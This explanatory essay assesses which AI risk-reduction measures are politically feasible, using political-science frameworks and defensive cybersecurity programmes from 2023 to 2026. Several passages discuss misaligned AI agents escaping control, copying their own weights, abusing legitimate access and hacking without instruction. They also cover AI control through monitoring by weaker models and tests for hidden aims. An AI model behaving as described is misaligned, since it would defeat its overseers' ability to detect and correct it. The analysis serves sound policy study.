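# Which AI risk-reduction strategies are politically feasible

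## What makes an AI safety measure politically feasible?

Risk-reduction measures for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws, programmes, research efforts and company practices proposed to make serious harm from AI less likely or less severe. Some, such as repairing faulty software, are work that organisations did long before anyone worried about AI. Others would need governments to restrain some of the world's largest companies, perhaps in agreement with rival states. A measure's political feasibility is, roughly, how likely it is to be put into practice and last, given who has authority over it and what those people want.

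Six kinds of measure differ widely in this respect:

| Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity | A team searches a hospital's software for weaknesses and repairs them before an intruder finds them. |
| Guarding model weights | A company keeps the numbers that make up a trained model on machines that only a few employees can reach, because anyone who copied the numbers could run the model. |
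| DNA synthesis screening | A firm that makes DNA to order checks each order for dangerous sequences before it ships. |
| Alignment research | A foundation pays a university group to study whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. |
| Rules for AI developers | A law obliges frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to let outsiders test a model before release. |
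| Slowing or stopping development | Several governments agree that no company may train a model above a certain size for a fixed period. |

These proposals also address different harms. Misuse means that people use an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious code. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since operators may notice the fault and switch the system off. Misuse does not require misalignment, since a criminal can do harm with a model that obeys every instruction. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), an essay on the first two years of campaigning for AI safety laws, lists both models that help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism and systems that can deceive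 or escape their users. The distinction matters politically because someone who doubts that AI could ever escape control may still want protection from hackers, and so has a reason to support some of these measures.

### What "feasible" means

A state of affairs is feasible, on the rough definition of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith in *Political Feasibility*, if people could actually bring it about. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns this into a yes-or-no test: an outcome O passes if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0, that is, an action that gives the outcome any chance at all. She keeps the test weak on purpose, so as not to discard very good outcomes too early, and concedes that it then does little work. Her preferred version is a matter of degree:

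SF(O) = P(O | A_max)

SF stands for scalar feasibility, and A_max is the available action that gives the outcome the highest probability. Facts about the economy, institutions and culture lower that probability without ruling the outcome out.

How feasible a measure is depends on who is acting. In Lawford-Smith's example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to lift North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants. She also counts only the reluctance of others, not the agent's own. A law on AI audits may therefore be highly feasible for a parliamentary majority that does not want it, and barely feasible for the campaigners who do. People usually discuss strategy from the campaigners' point of view, so the majority's unwillingness counts as an obstacle like any other.

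Feasibility covers obstacles of every sort, including political ones. In *On the notion of political feasibility*, Majone (1975) complained that analysts used the term loosely and often confused it with political cost or political opportunity. He wanted them to name the specific constraint, and sorted constraints into limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute its costs and benefits, and the institutional framework. This advice is sound, because saying that a bill needs sixty votes and has forty is much more useful than just calling it infeasible.

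A safety measure's political feasibility is separate from its technical feasibility and its effectiveness. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) grades ways to limit AI-written propaganda on their technical feasibility, social feasibility (political, legal and institutional), potential harm, and impact. Social feasibility depends on whether one actor could carry out the proposal alone, whether the key actors have an incentive to do so, and whether existing law and industry standards allow it. Finding and removing all AI-written text on the internet would end the problem, but it is neither technically nor socially feasible. Warning people about such text is much easier but achieves far less.

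Expert opinion suggests that technology is not the main obstacle to many current proposals. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI companies could take, and at least 91% considered the measures technically feasible. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it effectively. However, the experts gave these ratings on the assumption that the law requires the measure, the company executes it well, and a competent regulator oversees it, which sets aside nearly everything a politician would ask about. Fewer than 8% of the experts came from industry, whose cooperation most of the measures would need.

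### From agenda to survival

A measure that needs a law has to pass through several stages, with different people deciding at each. It must first reach the agenda, the limited set of problems that get officials' attention. Legislators, presidents and ministers control the agenda, but companies, campaigners and outside events also influence it. Public concern influences it inconsistently. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research by Schiff (2024) in which the US Congress's attention to AI followed public attention on social media when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics.

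Adoption is the formal decision, which in a legislature takes votes and often the signature of a president or governor. At this stage, a topic's popularity may matter less than how many seats each party holds and who can veto the bill. According to work that Signé reviews, attention to a topic tends to produce commitments before finished proposals, so most of the bargaining still lies ahead when a minister promises to act. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, failed at the adoption stage. Leicht reports that its critics largely kept opposing it even after substantive concessions.

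Once a measure passes, it needs funding. Legislatures set the budgets of public agencies, often in a separate vote from the one that created the duty, and an agency that can't hire inspectors will change very little. Implementation falls to agencies, which write and enforce the detailed rules, and to companies, whose engineers do most of the work. Signé describes how participation narrows to formal authorities when the decision is made and widens again during implementation. This gives opponents who lost the vote another chance to influence deadlines, exemptions and technical standards.

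The last stage is surviving a change of government. A US president can issue an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress, and the next president can withdraw it just as easily. A statute is slower to pass and harder to undo. In December 2024, just after Donald Trump's election victory, Leicht judged that President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and with it the power of the US AI Safety Institute. In Britain, by contrast, he saw the new Labour government mostly keeping the safety commitments its Conservative predecessor had made in 2023.

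Some measures avoid most political obstacles. A foundation's board can approve and fund a programme of alignment research in a single meeting, though it can also end the programme at the next one. A company's executives can tighten the security of its model weights without a legislature's approval.

### Timing, voters and who pays

One of political science's best-known frameworks for explaining why some measures pass and others stall comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984; updated edition 2013). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as meant for conditions of ambiguity, in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon pictured policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they should deal with. In the policy stream, experts work out proposals,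 whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period in which the streams come together. It may be opened by a crisis or by "policy entrepreneurs", who persistently push a proposal and look for the moment to attach it to a problem.

Leicht applies the idea to AI. Campaigners saw an opportunity when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and he thinks they asked for too much. Rules aimed at systems that did not yet exist created immediate paperwork and reporting duties, while the benefits were years away, and this led to organised opposition. New government institutes for studying AI met much less resistance, and he thinks campaigners should have concentrated on them. He admits that the argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

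Kingdon's framework has well-known weaknesses. A disaster does not automatically open a policy window. Signé cites Birkland's finding that much depends on how clear the causes and harms are and on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Critics also doubt that such a flexible framework yields testable predictions, and windows are easier to identify after they have closed.

The Overton window is a range of policies, unlike Kingdon's window, which is a period of time. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, and Russell (2006) wrote the Center's earliest published article on it for general readers. Russell compares the possible policies on an issue to a yardstick standing on end, with the most extreme policies at its two tips. Only a portion of the stick is politically possible at any one time, because politicians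 who stray beyond what their voters accept risk losing office. Overton's usual example was schooling. In the 1980s, a Michigan politician could propose small changes for home schooling but could not seriously contemplate charter schools. Later, politicians could advocate charter schools without losing at the polls. Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) adds the example of American drink-driving laws, which campaigners took decades to tighten and which no politician could now comfortably propose to weaken.

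Overton developed the idea of the window to explain to potential donors how a think tank influences policy, and the idea's limits reflect that purpose. It includes no method for measuring where the window's edges are, and it doesn't establish what moves them. People who work on AI disagree about whether radical demands widen the window or narrow it.

James Q. Wilson looked instead at who bears a policy's costs and who receives its benefits. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page *The Politics of Regulation*, he explored the question in the final chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it in the conclusion to *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection he edited. Concentrated costs fall on a few people or firms, who notice them and have good reason to organise, while diffuse costs are spread thinly over many people, most of whom never notice. The same distinction applies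 to benefits, and combining the two gives four types of politics. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's.

| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Interest-group politics: limits on chip exports cost chipmakers sales and protect domestic AI companies from foreign rivals. | Client politics: taxpayers fund grants to a few security firms. |
| **Diffuse benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: a few frontier developers pay for compulsory audits that make everyone a little safer. | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a national plan for AI emergencies that anyone might need. |

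Compulsory audits look unpromising under Wilson's scheme, since companies know what the rule will cost them and the public hardly knows it exists. Such measures do sometimes pass, however. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* credits his scheme with countering the cynical belief that special interests always win, and notes that entrepreneurial politics was unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994. Perceived costs matter as much as real ones. The existing situation matters too, because Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy, as *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) points out. A law that requires what companies already do voluntarily changes little for them, so they have less reason to fight it. Wilson's four categories are a guide to who will probably get involved and on which side, but the teaching text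 *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* cautions that they are not a robust theory for predicting outcomes.

### Weighing chance against effect

High feasibility does not by itself make a measure worth pursuing. Lawford-Smith observes that an unlikely outcome can deserve the effort if it would be very good, while a modest one deserves it only if it is likely. A simple formula captures the trade:

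**expected risk reduction = chance of adoption × chance of implementation once adopted × effect if implemented**

The chance of adoption covers both getting the measure onto the agenda and winning the formal decision. The chance of implementation is how likely it is that, once the authorities adopt the measure, the money arrives, agencies and companies do the work, and the arrangement outlasts the next election. The effect is the share of the total risk that the measure would remove if it worked as planned.

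A hypothetical programme of government grants for repairing vulnerable software has an 80% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 75% chance of implementation. Once implemented, it would remove 5% of the risk. A hypothetical strict licensing law for frontier developers has a 10% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 50% chance of implementation, but it would remove 40% of the risk.

- Grants: 0.80 × 0.75 × 5% = 3%
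- Licensing: 0.10 × 0.50 × 40% = 2%

The grants have the larger expected reduction, although licensing would be eight times as effective if it were in force. If a change of government raised the licensing law's chance of adoption from 10% to 20% and nothing else changed, the law's expected reduction would be 0.20 × 0.50 × 40% = 4%, which is more than that of the grants. The two measures have the same expected reduction when the law's chance of adoption is 15%.

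Few people could say with confidence whether an untried bill has a 10% or a 20% chance of passing, and in this example that difference is enough to reverse the ranking. The formula also leaves out any harm the measure itself might cause, which Goldstein and colleagues treat as a separate criterion. It also treats each attempt as independent. Leicht expects the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective next time because they now know one another and know which arguments work, so a failed attempt may lower the odds of a later one. A campaigner with limited time also has to consider how much extra effort would raise the odds, since a bill that will pass anyway gains nothing from more help.

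Estimates of political feasibility need a date because feasibility changes over time. In *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (1969), Dror defined it partly as a range of "time-sensitive" policy alternatives, which shifts with the intentions of the main actors, public opinion and the rules under which they operate. Feasibility has shifted quickly for AI. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but by early 2025 the same series of meetings had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US vice president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone recalls the episode in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* and argues that interest will rise again at some point, perhaps after an accident or a change of government. Campaigners can therefore draft blueprints for regulation now, while it has little chance, so that the text is ready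 when the odds improve. The invented licensing law would be a candidate, since it is worth less than the grants today but would be worth more once its chance of adoption passed 15%.

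## Why does fear of human attackers help measures pass?

Advocates need not wait for a government to regain interest in AI safety. Whittlestone also suggests taking the current level of interest as given and proposing measures that reduce AI risk while "genuinely" serving another of the government's existing goals. One of her examples is preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which governments have reason to do anyway because criminals and hostile states already attack such systems.

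A broad motive is a reason to support a measure that people accept even if they disagree about whether AI could escape control. Fear of human attackers is the most obvious one for AI. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025) reports a poll of 1,509 US adults in which 85% were concerned about cyberattacks using AI and 9% were not. The 85% includes 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned, and the pollster raised the subject, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would base their vote on it. But it shows that advocates of protection from hackers need not persuade the public that the threat exists. According to the broad-motive argument, measures against this threat therefore have better political prospects than measures that only prevent loss of control, even when the two would reduce risk equally.

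### Counting supporters

Imagine a legislature of 100 members in which a bill needs 51 votes. Forty-five members worry about hackers and 20 worry about loss of control. Ten of them worry about both, so adding the two groups together counts those ten twice. A bill that addresses both worries starts with

45 + 20 − 10 = 55 supporters,

and a bill that addresses only loss of control starts with 20. A bill that addresses only hackers starts with 45, which is also too few.

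Support for a bill that addresses both worries depends on how much the two groups overlap. If all 20 members who worry about loss of control also worried about hackers, the bill would have 45 supporters and fail. If the two groups had no members in common, it would have 65. Advocates therefore gain little from listing five justifications for a measure if the same people find all five convincing.

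If six of the bill's 55 supporters withdraw their support because of its cost, 49 remain and it fails. The example also assumes that every worried member votes for the bill and everyone else votes against it, whereas many real legislators have no firm view and follow their party. Still, it shows that a second motive can give a bill a majority that neither motive would produce alone, and that this majority may be small.

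An accepted threat also has people already working on it. Governments have agencies that investigate computer intrusions, companies have security departments with budgets, and universities train people to work in both. Lawmakers who want to protect AI companies' computers can therefore give the work to an existing agency, while those who want to prevent loss of control may first have to create an inspectorate and then find staff who know what to inspect. Basing a measure on a widely accepted threat can thus make it more likely to be implemented as well as adopted.

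But the agencies that take on this work have their own priorities. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that AI poses real national security risks, but warns that trusting the security approach blindly could leave frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees. He wants civilian agencies, the legislature and outside organisations to share the power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the language of an AI arms race weakens long-established safety-engineering principles, under which many AI systems would count as too unsafe for military use. Fear of a foreign enemy can be a reason to deploy AI models sooner and with less testing, as well as to guard them more carefully.

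### Agreement without a shared theory

The other part of the argument is that nobody has to settle whether AI could escape control before voting for a measure with a broad motive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this kind of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a result and on a modest explanation for it without agreeing on the fundamental principle behind it. For example, some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because ecosystems need the species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

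One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past. Sunstein's 1995 law review article on the same idea, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes the general method of moving to something more particular when people disagree about an abstraction.

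Such agreements also make defeat easier to accept. Sunstein writes that the losing side loses only that one decision and doesn't have to hear that its deepest convictions are wrong. A senator can vote to protect AI model weights from thieves without conceding anything about machine takeover, and a colleague who fears a takeover can support the same measure without mentioning that fear or giving it up.

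Sunstein calls these virtues partial. People can agree on a bad rule, and the average of past criminal sentences may reflect past prejudice. He was also writing mainly about judges, who must decide many cases quickly and have no mandate to remake society. He notes that grand theories face no such taboo in democratic politics, and that they played a role in the New Deal and environmentalism. This limits how useful the idea is for AI policy. A bill that requires better locks can avoid the question of whether AI might escape control, but a proposal to halt a whole industry probably can't, because people asked to give up that much will want to know why.

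Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to the division between researchers who work on AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who work on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They recommend such an agreement when the underlying disagreement looks hard to resolve soon and the practical problem is urgent. Policies against AI-written disinformation are one of their candidates, since both groups have reason to worry about a public that can't tell what is true. They also suggest rules for military AI and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. They argue that these agreements can last, because a well-drafted policy that does not assume AI will become much more capable remains useful whether or not it does.

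Stix and Maas support their claim that unity helps with three historical cases, and they say that they assume a united community has more influence than a divided one. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals, and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to involve politicians in the responsible development of their technology. These cases illustrate the claim without testing it, since a community may be united because its problem is easy. The cases also concern experts, who have more reason than legislators to care whether their allies share their theory.

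Stix and Maas name several weaknesses of such agreements. One is that people may settle on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which everyone accepts because it commits nobody to anything. They recommend staying close to specific, actionable policies. Another is brittleness, because people who never discussed their reasons do not know where their agreement ends. Suppose one group of legislators supports guarding model weights because it fears foreign spies, and another because it fears that a model might copy itself elsewhere. They can vote together for years. But if an AI company then lets its own AI agents work on the machines that hold the weights, the second group will object, while the first will see no problem because there is no intruder.

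Experts on AI risk may also agree that a danger is serious while fearing different causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, asking them to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments took no new measures. The definition covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failure, so an expert who feared only terrorists could give it the same score as one who feared only misaligned AI. This breadth makes the category a good basis for a coalition, but we can't tell from the score how many of the experts were worried about misalignment.

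### Which measures work against which attackers?

A broad motive helps to reduce the risk of losing control only if the measure that it gets passed also works against a misaligned AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treats security as part of the answer to misalignment. Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, sets out four "plays", each of which could help even if the others went badly: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. (He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which bears most directly on the third.)

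He argues for security mainly as a way to prevent theft. A careful developer's precautions achieve little if someone less careful can steal the finished model and run it. He thinks a handful of very good security specialists could make theft by a foreign state difficult and unreliable. Even imperfect protection would help, he thinks, if it made each attempt take months, which the developer could use for alignment research. Security also supports his proposed standards, under which a company whose model could copy itself and survive on its own would have to pass independent break-in tests before releasing it. He mentions containing a misaligned AI directly, in an environment secure enough to hold systems more capable than humans, but calls this possibility "somewhat far-fetched".

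In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd draws a more direct connection, arguing that weak security makes it easier both for bad actors to steal models and for AI agents to escape or hack other AI companies. "Lock down the labs" is one of his eleven priorities, and he looks for measures that help, or at least do no harm, on many different views of AI. His method is close to the broad-motive argument, but the views he considers are those of people he respects in the field. Legislators hold a wider range of views, and some would consider another of his priorities, preparing an international slowdown, harmful.

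Alignment research has a commercial motive, though it looks like the measure with the narrowest one. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a system is a more useful product if it does what its developer intends. Such a system is also more likely to refuse when a customer asks for help with a bioweapon. But companies already have good reason to pay for work that makes their products more useful, so a government grant may replace money they would have spent anyway. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves the product.

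Karnofsky faces the same problem with security. Some people argue that AI companies can hire ordinary security staff, who do not need to care about existential risk, so people who do care should work on something else. He disagrees, although one more advocate does matter less when others already want the measure.

The table shows whether each of seven measures helps against each of four threats. An outside hacker breaks into an AI company's computers or someone else's. A malicious user has an ordinary customer account. A company insider works for the AI developer and abuses that position. "Yes" means the measure helps, though it won't stop every attempt.

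| Measure | Outside hacker | Malicious user | Company insider | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws in widely used software | Yes | Yes, if the user wants help with a break-in | Little: insiders already have access | Partly: it blocks break-ins but not abuse of access the AI already has |
| Keeping model weights on isolated machines | Yes | No: customers use the model without touching the weights | Partly: a few employees still have access | Partly: the AI has more trouble copying itself elsewhere |
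| Limiting staff access and requiring a colleague's approval | Partly: a stolen password opens less | No | Yes | Only if the limits also apply to AI agents |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | No: a thief can run the model without them | Yes | Little: some employees can turn them off | Little: the AI may act without a request |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes, if the hacker orders DNA | Yes, if the user orders DNA | Yes, if the insider orders DNA | Yes, if the AI orders DNA |
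| Alignment research | No | Partly: the model refuses more harmful requests | No, if the insider decides what the model should do | Yes |
| Testing models for hidden aims | Partly: tests may reveal tampering with training data | No | Partly: tests may reveal a secret loyalty to one person | Yes |

The effectiveness of DNA screening depends least on who the attacker is, because the firm checks the order as well as the customer. The effectiveness of alignment research depends heavily on who the attacker is, because a model that faithfully obeys its developer is more dangerous if the developer wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". Filters and isolated machines each protect against a threat that the other misses.

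### When the attacker already has a password

Defences against outsiders work by identifying who belongs. A firewall blocks connections from outside the network, and a login page checks whether a password is valid. An AI agent that writes code for its developer passes both checks because the developer gave it a login. Neither check reveals what the agent is trying to achieve. If it copies a file it shouldn't, that copy may look just like the hundreds it made that day for good reasons.

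Employees pose the same problem, and measures against dishonest employees carry over better to AI agents. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that companies let very few staff see particularly sensitive information, and only with approval from other employees. A company could likewise give its AI agents narrow permissions, record everything they do, and require a second approval for anything dangerous.

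But controls on employees also depend on the employees being human. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between making a harmful act difficult and threatening to punish it, and the threat of punishment does much to keep staff honest. Dismissal or prison may not deter software. A colleague can review one engineer's requests, but perhaps not those of a thousand agents working through the night. If the company has another copy of the same model review them, both copies may have the same fault. This is why some researchers work on what Todd calls "AI control", which includes ways of using many weaker AIs to monitor a stronger one.

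Some losses of control would not involve a break-in. Bernardi and colleagues discuss cyberterrorism and loss of control as separate threats, and they describe the second as gradual, with society relying more and more on AI systems to make its decisions. In that scenario, nobody steals anything, and every system has permission to do what it does. A law that advocates win by warning of hackers will do almost nothing about this danger. Protection against it is part of what advocates may give up if they never mention loss of control.

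### Breadth or cost?

If the broad-motive argument is right, we would expect measures that also protect against human attackers to pass sooner and more often than measures that cost industry about as much but address only loss of control. We would also expect the supporters of a successful measure to give different reasons for it. When legislators bargain over a bill, we would expect them to give up first the clauses that protect only against a system escaping control. Finally, we would expect agencies to be quicker to carry out measures that resemble work they already do.

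The argument would be doubtful if cheap measures aimed only at loss of control passed easily, or if measures with several popular justifications kept stalling. When judging how broad a measure's appeal was, we should count only the reasons people accepted before the vote, because it is easy to find a second reason for almost anything afterwards. For example, someone could defend a halt to AI training as a way to save electricity.

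The main rival explanation is that cybersecurity measures pass because they are cheap for the companies concerned, and that fear of hackers has little to do with it. Companies protect their own business when they repair their software, but may lose it if they stop training models. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a 2026 forum post for advocates, supports both explanations. It recommends publicising incidents that would persuade even a sceptic who cares mainly about national security, which is the broad-motive strategy. But it attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, primarily to the discovery of harmless substitutes that cost little to adopt, and less to warnings about cancer.

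*The current bottleneck is political will* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would probably deal with much of the misalignment problem, but that he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or appetite to carry out. If he is right, even managers who accept the danger will leave many of the measures undone, and giving them another reason to act may not help unless acting is also profitable.

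The two explanations are difficult to separate because a broad motive often makes a measure cheaper. Where companies already employ security staff for their own reasons, for example, a new security rule adds less to their bills. The explanations predict different results only for cheap measures with a narrow motive, such as a small grant programme for studying deception in AI models, and expensive measures with a broad one, such as protecting model weights against a determined foreign state. If the grants win support and the protection of model weights doesn't, cost is the better explanation.

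DNA screening fits neither explanation well. It is relatively cheap, it guards against terrorists, whom nearly everyone fears, and even the industry supports it. Yet both forum posts criticize the continued lack of a US law requiring it. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* attributes the delay to a slow Congress with other priorities and the absence of any recent attack. Widespread fear and low cost may remove opposition to a measure without making it urgent.

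Fear of human attackers may also lose its special advantage. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals that September, as several prominent cyber incidents added to concern that developers were losing control of their models. When an AI agent hacks a company without being instructed to, the incident is both a cyberattack and a failure of control. If 50 of the 100 imaginary legislators came to worry about loss of control, a bill that addressed only that worry would be one vote short of a majority. If such bills still failed by wide margins, their narrow motive would no longer explain it, and cost would be the first thing to examine.

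## What support has defensive cybersecurity received?

The broad-motive argument should be strongest for defensive cybersecurity, since hardly anyone opposes protection from hackers. Between 2023 and 2026, the US government paid for a contest in automatic software repair, two AI companies gave defenders early access to their best hacking models, and President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. But under his administration, the country's civilian cyber agency has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025.

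### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI could find vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an intruder can exploit) and write patches (code changes that remove them) without human help. Teams built systems around language models and ran them on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, says open-source software was chosen because critical infrastructure depends on it and people struggle to find and repair its flaws on a large scale.

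The organisers planted flaws in real software projects written in C and Java, so they knew how many there were to find. In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). They also found one real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, their systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), at an average of 45 minutes per patch. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing, or roughly $152 for each successful task. Even if we attribute the whole sum to the 43 patches, each cost about $8,300, not counting the teams' labour.

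The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which were a harder test. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java but none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, but the failure matters because much of the oldest and most widely used system software is written in C.

DARPA set aside $29.5 million for prizes over the whole contest. ARPA-H, the government health-research agency that joined the project in 2024, reports in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that Team Atlanta won $4 million in the final, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Finalists had to agree to release their systems for others to use. The Record reported a further $1.4 million for teams that could show they had put their technology into critical infrastructure. This was about a twentieth of the prize money, so the government spent far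 more on developing these tools than on getting them used.

The contest was politically easy. It imposed no new duties on companies, paid its participants, and continued after President Trump succeeded President Biden.

### A head start for defenders

DARPA wanted everyone to have the winning tools, but AI companies have kept their strongest hacking tools from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it feared that hackers could use it for devastating attacks on critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes an accidentally leaked Anthropic blog post that predicted a wave of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

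Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. It listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its partners, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in model credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits buy Anthropic's own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. On 2 June it announced plans to widen access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

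OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which started in May 2026 and gives different defenders different levels of access. CyberScoop reported that at launch OpenAI reserved the most capable level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under controlled conditions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complained that ordinary models refused their requests. On 10 August OpenAI therefore offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. In OpenAI's own test of hacking tasks, such as getting around a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests and Sol completed 1.5%, CyberScoop reported. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol, the gap probably reflects Sol's refusals more than a difference in skill. OpenAI also recruited 16 security companies, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more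 trusted hands* (2026) describes building OpenAI's models into products that defenders already use.

A few days before offering GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because tests showed that it had critical hacking abilities. It began releasing Astra in September with the same division between the public and defenders. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company plans to loosen the limits for defenders through Daybreak.

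The obvious objection is that these tools also help attackers. A model that finds vulnerabilities in a bank's software for the bank can find the same ones for a thief, and the search itself doesn't reveal who requested it. OpenAI accepts that its models have this dual use. Like Anthropic, it responds by staging access, giving defenders the model first so they can fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers have anything as good.

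Giving defenders early access to a model works only if attackers can't get hold of it too. Each additional partner adds accounts that attackers could steal, and OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". The head start must also be long enough for defenders to make repairs. Anthropic expects that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI capabilities will probably advance substantially within months.

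Staged access, which gives defenders a model before criminals have an equal one, mainly protects organisations that patch quickly. Many of those are large companies like the ones Anthropic chose as partners. Suppose defenders get a six-month head start and find a serious flaw on the first day. A cloud company that installs the patch within a week is safe from that flaw for good, but a water utility that updates its control software every two years remains open to attack for 18 months after the head start ends. Publishing the patch may even make the utility less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Staged access is still better than giving everyone the model on the same day.

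### How Mythos Preview led to Executive Order 14409

The release of Mythos Preview changed the politics of AI in Washington. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April and discussed Mythos among other topics. The administration then sped up its existing work on AI security, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Officials spent weeks negotiating the text of an executive order, and Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support.

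The order still nearly failed. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some guests were already on flights. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call the text due to be signed "about as mild an intervention" as a serious response could be. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to the president between the previous evening and the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

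That description is strange, because the draft dealt almost entirely with hackers. Opponents can evidently treat a measure as narrow even when its motive is broad. But not all of Trump's supporters saw it that way. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from the president's movement had urged him to require testing of advanced models, which would have gone much further than the draft.

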